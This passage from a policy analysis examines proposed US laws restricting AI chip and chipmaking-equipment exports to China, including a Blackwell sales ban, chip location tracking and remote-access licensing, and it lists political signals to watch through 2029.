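For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the ban starts at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia designed the A800 and H20 to fit earlier rules, but it could not avoid this ban by designing a new chip for China with a TPP just under 21,000. The January rule also excludes new chips from favorable review, but BIS can change that rule without Congress.

Under the bill, BIS would have to certify before licensing an H200 sale that the buyer does not and will not support China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly. That would be hard to do for Tencent, which the Defense Department lists as a Chinese military company. BIS would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the American lead in installed computing power. A strict reading of this requirement could rule out any large sale. The bill would also cancel existing licenses and block new ones until two weeks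 after Commerce sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

Senators put a milder version into their defense bill in July, judging by the summary in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). For the weaker chips, Commerce would certify that a sale did not undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, violate existing controls or give unauthorized parties remote access. Most of these conditions resemble those in the January rule, so BIS could probably certify any sale it was already willing to approve. The summary does not mention canceling existing licenses. The July version also shortened the ban on the strongest chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news item that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026).

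The April bill would also benefit American cloud companies. A "trusted" US company could send chips it still owned to most countries without a license, provided it kept at least half its AI computing power in the United States. The AI Diffusion Rule had set the same minimum. Trump's officials abandoned that rule, but senators from both parties revived this part of it.

### Finding chips and restricting machines

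The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, so that officials could detect smuggling. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message from a nearby server and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away:

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000

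Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a fast reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would prove that the chip had not moved to Shenzhen, although a slow reply would prove little because networks are often slow. The check also depends on the chip's code staying secret, and it cannot identify a customer who is using the chip remotely.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that another part of the defense bill would order Commerce to require licenses for remote access to AI chips. BIS had already restricted large rentals to Chinese companies in November, amid doubts about its legal authority. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that the House has passed, would settle those doubts by giving BIS explicit authority. But BIS could choose not to use that authority, whereas an order from Congress would make it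 harder for a later president to drop the control.

The MATCH Act would push allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire said the version in the defense bill was softer than the original, but would still ban exports to China of several critical machines that it can now buy, if they use American technology. A Dutch or Japanese company whose machine depends on American parts or software would have to redesign it or give up the sale. The threat is meant to make partner governments adopt their own controls first.

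This resembles what McGuire recommended to Congress in 2025. If the partners wrote matching rules into their own laws, the controls could outlast several administrations. If they refused, their companies would have more reason to design machines without American parts.

### Why these measures got further than GAIN AI

In 2025, Banks had tried a different approach with his GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before selling advanced chips abroad (MacKenzie, *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*). If Nvidia had 100,000 chips to sell and American customers ordered 90,000, it could have offered the other 10,000 to foreign buyers, however powerful the chips were. If American orders fell to 60,000, it could have exported up to 40,000. The AI Overwatch Act instead limits the power of the chips, so weak American demand would not allow any Blackwell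 sales to China.

The Senate passed GAIN AI in October 2025 as part of its defense bill, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The House bill had no similar provision. Opponents doubted that American buyers faced a shortage and warned that more controls could drive partners to rival suppliers, according to Mondaq. Nvidia lobbied against the measure with White House support, and negotiators removed it. Banks says GAIN AI's core principles survived in the January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders.

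In 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced versions of all three new measures with support from both parties, so the Senate was no longer alone. Banks presented the AI Overwatch Act as a way to reinforce Trump's own refusal to sell Blackwells, which made it harder for the White House to oppose. Huang, the industry's most effective advocate, also became the subject of congressional inquiries. Scott approved the three measures shortly before the hearing with Huang, which allowed negotiators to include them.

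The scandal explains the three measures' progress in December better than their origin, since senators had added them to their defense bill in July, months before Huang resigned. The elections explain even less, because the Congress considering the measures was elected in 2024. Neither chamber's vote on its defense bill is a good measure of support for chip controls. In July, Democrats blocked debate on the Senate bill because of its cost and the war in Iran, which delayed chip measures they supported. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that the war was again the main dispute a week later, when the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, mostly along party lines.

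Attaching the measures to a defense bill protects them from a veto aimed at chips alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. Trump vetoed an earlier defense bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him.

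### The ban would probably end before the next president arrives

If the 18 months begin when Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the ban ends in June 2028, about five months before the presidential election and seven months before the inauguration on January 20, 2029. An 18-month ban would have to start in late July 2027 or later to last until the inauguration.

The Business Times describes the ban as lasting "at least" 18 months, and Congress could renew it. The natural place to do so would be the defense bill due at the end of 2027, because the following year's bill would normally pass in December 2028, six months too late. The Democratic majorities would therefore need to act in their first year. They would need enough Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

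If Congress let the ban lapse, BIS's regulations would still restrict sales of Blackwells to China, with a presumption of denial for chips as powerful as the B300. But Trump could change those regulations during his last seven months in office, and his successor could change them on the first day. The 2029 handover could therefore start from almost the same legal position as the one in 2025, unless Congress renewed the ban or the other measures lasted longer.

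### Objections from companies, governments and supporters of controls

Nvidia and AMD spent September lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills 2026). After the election, former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the measures would harm the American chip industry and that Congress should pass the defense bill without them. The 18-month ban matters less to Nvidia commercially than this opposition suggests, because Trump already refuses to let it sell Blackwells to China. The ban would mainly remove the chance of him changing his mind. The tracking requirement also applies to sales outside China, so it could affect much more of Nvidia's business.

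The White House had not publicly stated its view of the three measures by mid-July. It has a reason to dislike them even if it agrees with the current limits, because a president cannot offer Beijing chips that are illegal to sell to China. Trump was able to use the ZTE ban and the rule on subsidiaries in trade talks because he had the power to suspend them. A ban he could not lift could also help him, though, because he could tell Beijing that he had no power to offer Blackwell chips.

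Partner governments have the most at stake in the MATCH Act, because Washington could overrule their decisions about what their companies may sell. That gives them reason to object, though they might also prefer fixed terms set by Congress to demands that change with each administration. Beijing objected publicly in July, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

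Members who want stricter controls also have reason to be disappointed. The lawmakers behind the early House version wanted to stop H200 shipments, but the Senate's version leaves H200s available under license. Rocco still called the inclusion of all three measures a major step in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, written for an advocacy group that supports them. That is fair for the tracking and equipment measures, which would add new requirements. The Blackwell ban adds less, since it writes an existing refusal into law for a period in which Trump might have kept it anyway.

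### What to watch in January 2027

The signals below are the kinds that preceded the 2025 handover. Their interpretations are based on how those signals worked then and are not forecasts. Trump's earlier record and the compliance dates were better guides to his policy than campaign statements, so the deadlines deserve more attention than speeches by the new majority.

| Signal | Where and when to look | What it would suggest |
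|---|---|---|
| Plans of the new majority | First bills and hearing schedules, January and February | Bills to extend the Blackwell ban point toward rules fixed in statute; hearings alone leave policy with Trump |
| Appointments | Any replacement for Lutnick or Kessler, and the nominee's Senate hearing | A nominee who promises to coordinate equipment controls points toward allies; one chosen to increase exports points toward bilateral deals |
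| Company lobbying | Quarterly disclosure reports, due January 20 and April 20 | Requests for workable tracking standards suggest that companies expect the law to last; requests for waivers suggest that they expect deals |
| Regulatory docket | Federal Register, and comments on the November rule until January 19 | Another rule like the Emirati one points toward bilateral deals; exemptions for countries with matching controls point toward allies |
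| Deadlines | January 10 for the American suspension of the subsidiaries rule, January 27 for China's suspension of its mineral ban, April 6 for G42's license-free status | Matching extensions point toward continued bargaining with Beijing; a lapse on either side points toward unilateral restriction |
| Presidential documents | Trump's statement if he signs the defense bill | An objection that the chip provisions intrude on his powers suggests weak enforcement of the statute |

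The January 10 deadline comes a week after the new Congress meets. If BIS extends the suspension again, Democrats will have an early chance to ask what the United States got in return. They could not force BIS to apply the rule without passing a law, so the administration's answer would be a better guide to policy than their complaints.

Republican support could also affect whether the ban is renewed. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the November rule and said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy." Renewal becomes more plausible if Republicans who share that view keep backing new limits under Democratic leadership. Without their support, even a popular bill could fail to get 60 votes in the Senate.

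### What to watch before January 2029

Trump cannot run again, so a new president will take office in 2029 whichever party wins. The signals will appear over about two years. As with the 2027 signals, the table shows what each would suggest if it appeared, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

| Signal | Where and when to look | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign statements | Party platforms and debates, 2028 | A promise to renew the ban points toward statute; talk of trade concessions for chips points toward bilateral deals |
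| Outside policy plans | Blueprints from think tanks and advocacy groups, 2027 and 2028 | Detailed plans for joint equipment controls point toward allies, but only if the candidate adopts them |
| Candidates' records | Votes on the defense bills of 2026 and 2027, and conduct in earlier posts | Repeated votes for limits despite industry opposition point toward statute; past deals point toward more of them |
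| Company lobbying | Disclosure reports before the ban lapses, probably in June 2028 | A campaign against renewal suggests that companies see a chance to sell Blackwells |
| Appointments | November 2028 to January 2029 | Officials who negotiated the 2023 controls point toward allies; investors or trade negotiators point toward bilateral deals |
| Regulatory docket | Rules issued from summer 2028 to January 2029 | New country exemptions would leave deals in place; new restrictions on China would be awkward to repeal |
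| First-day memoranda | January 20, 2029 | A review with deadlines for talks with partners points toward allies; a general call for toughness says little |

Candidates' statements will be most useful if they specify which chips China could buy and what Beijing would have to give in return, because voters could check those terms afterward. A candidate's vote for the Blackwell ban in 2026 would still leave open whether they would accept such a limit as president, because members of Congress often favor limits on presidential power that they might resent if elected president.

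If Congress does nothing before the ban expires in June 2028, both presidential campaigns may have to take a clear position on restoring it, at a time when Trump can still approve sales.

Timing will also affect how easily the next administration can undo late rules. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules issued during roughly the last few months of the old one. The agency then cannot issue a substantially similar rule without a new law. A president taking office in 2029 with friendly majorities in Congress could use the act to cancel a late rule that opened sales to China, and BIS could not easily bring it back. The president might prefer to have BIS repeal a late restriction, because BIS would keep the power to impose it again if talks with Beijing failed.
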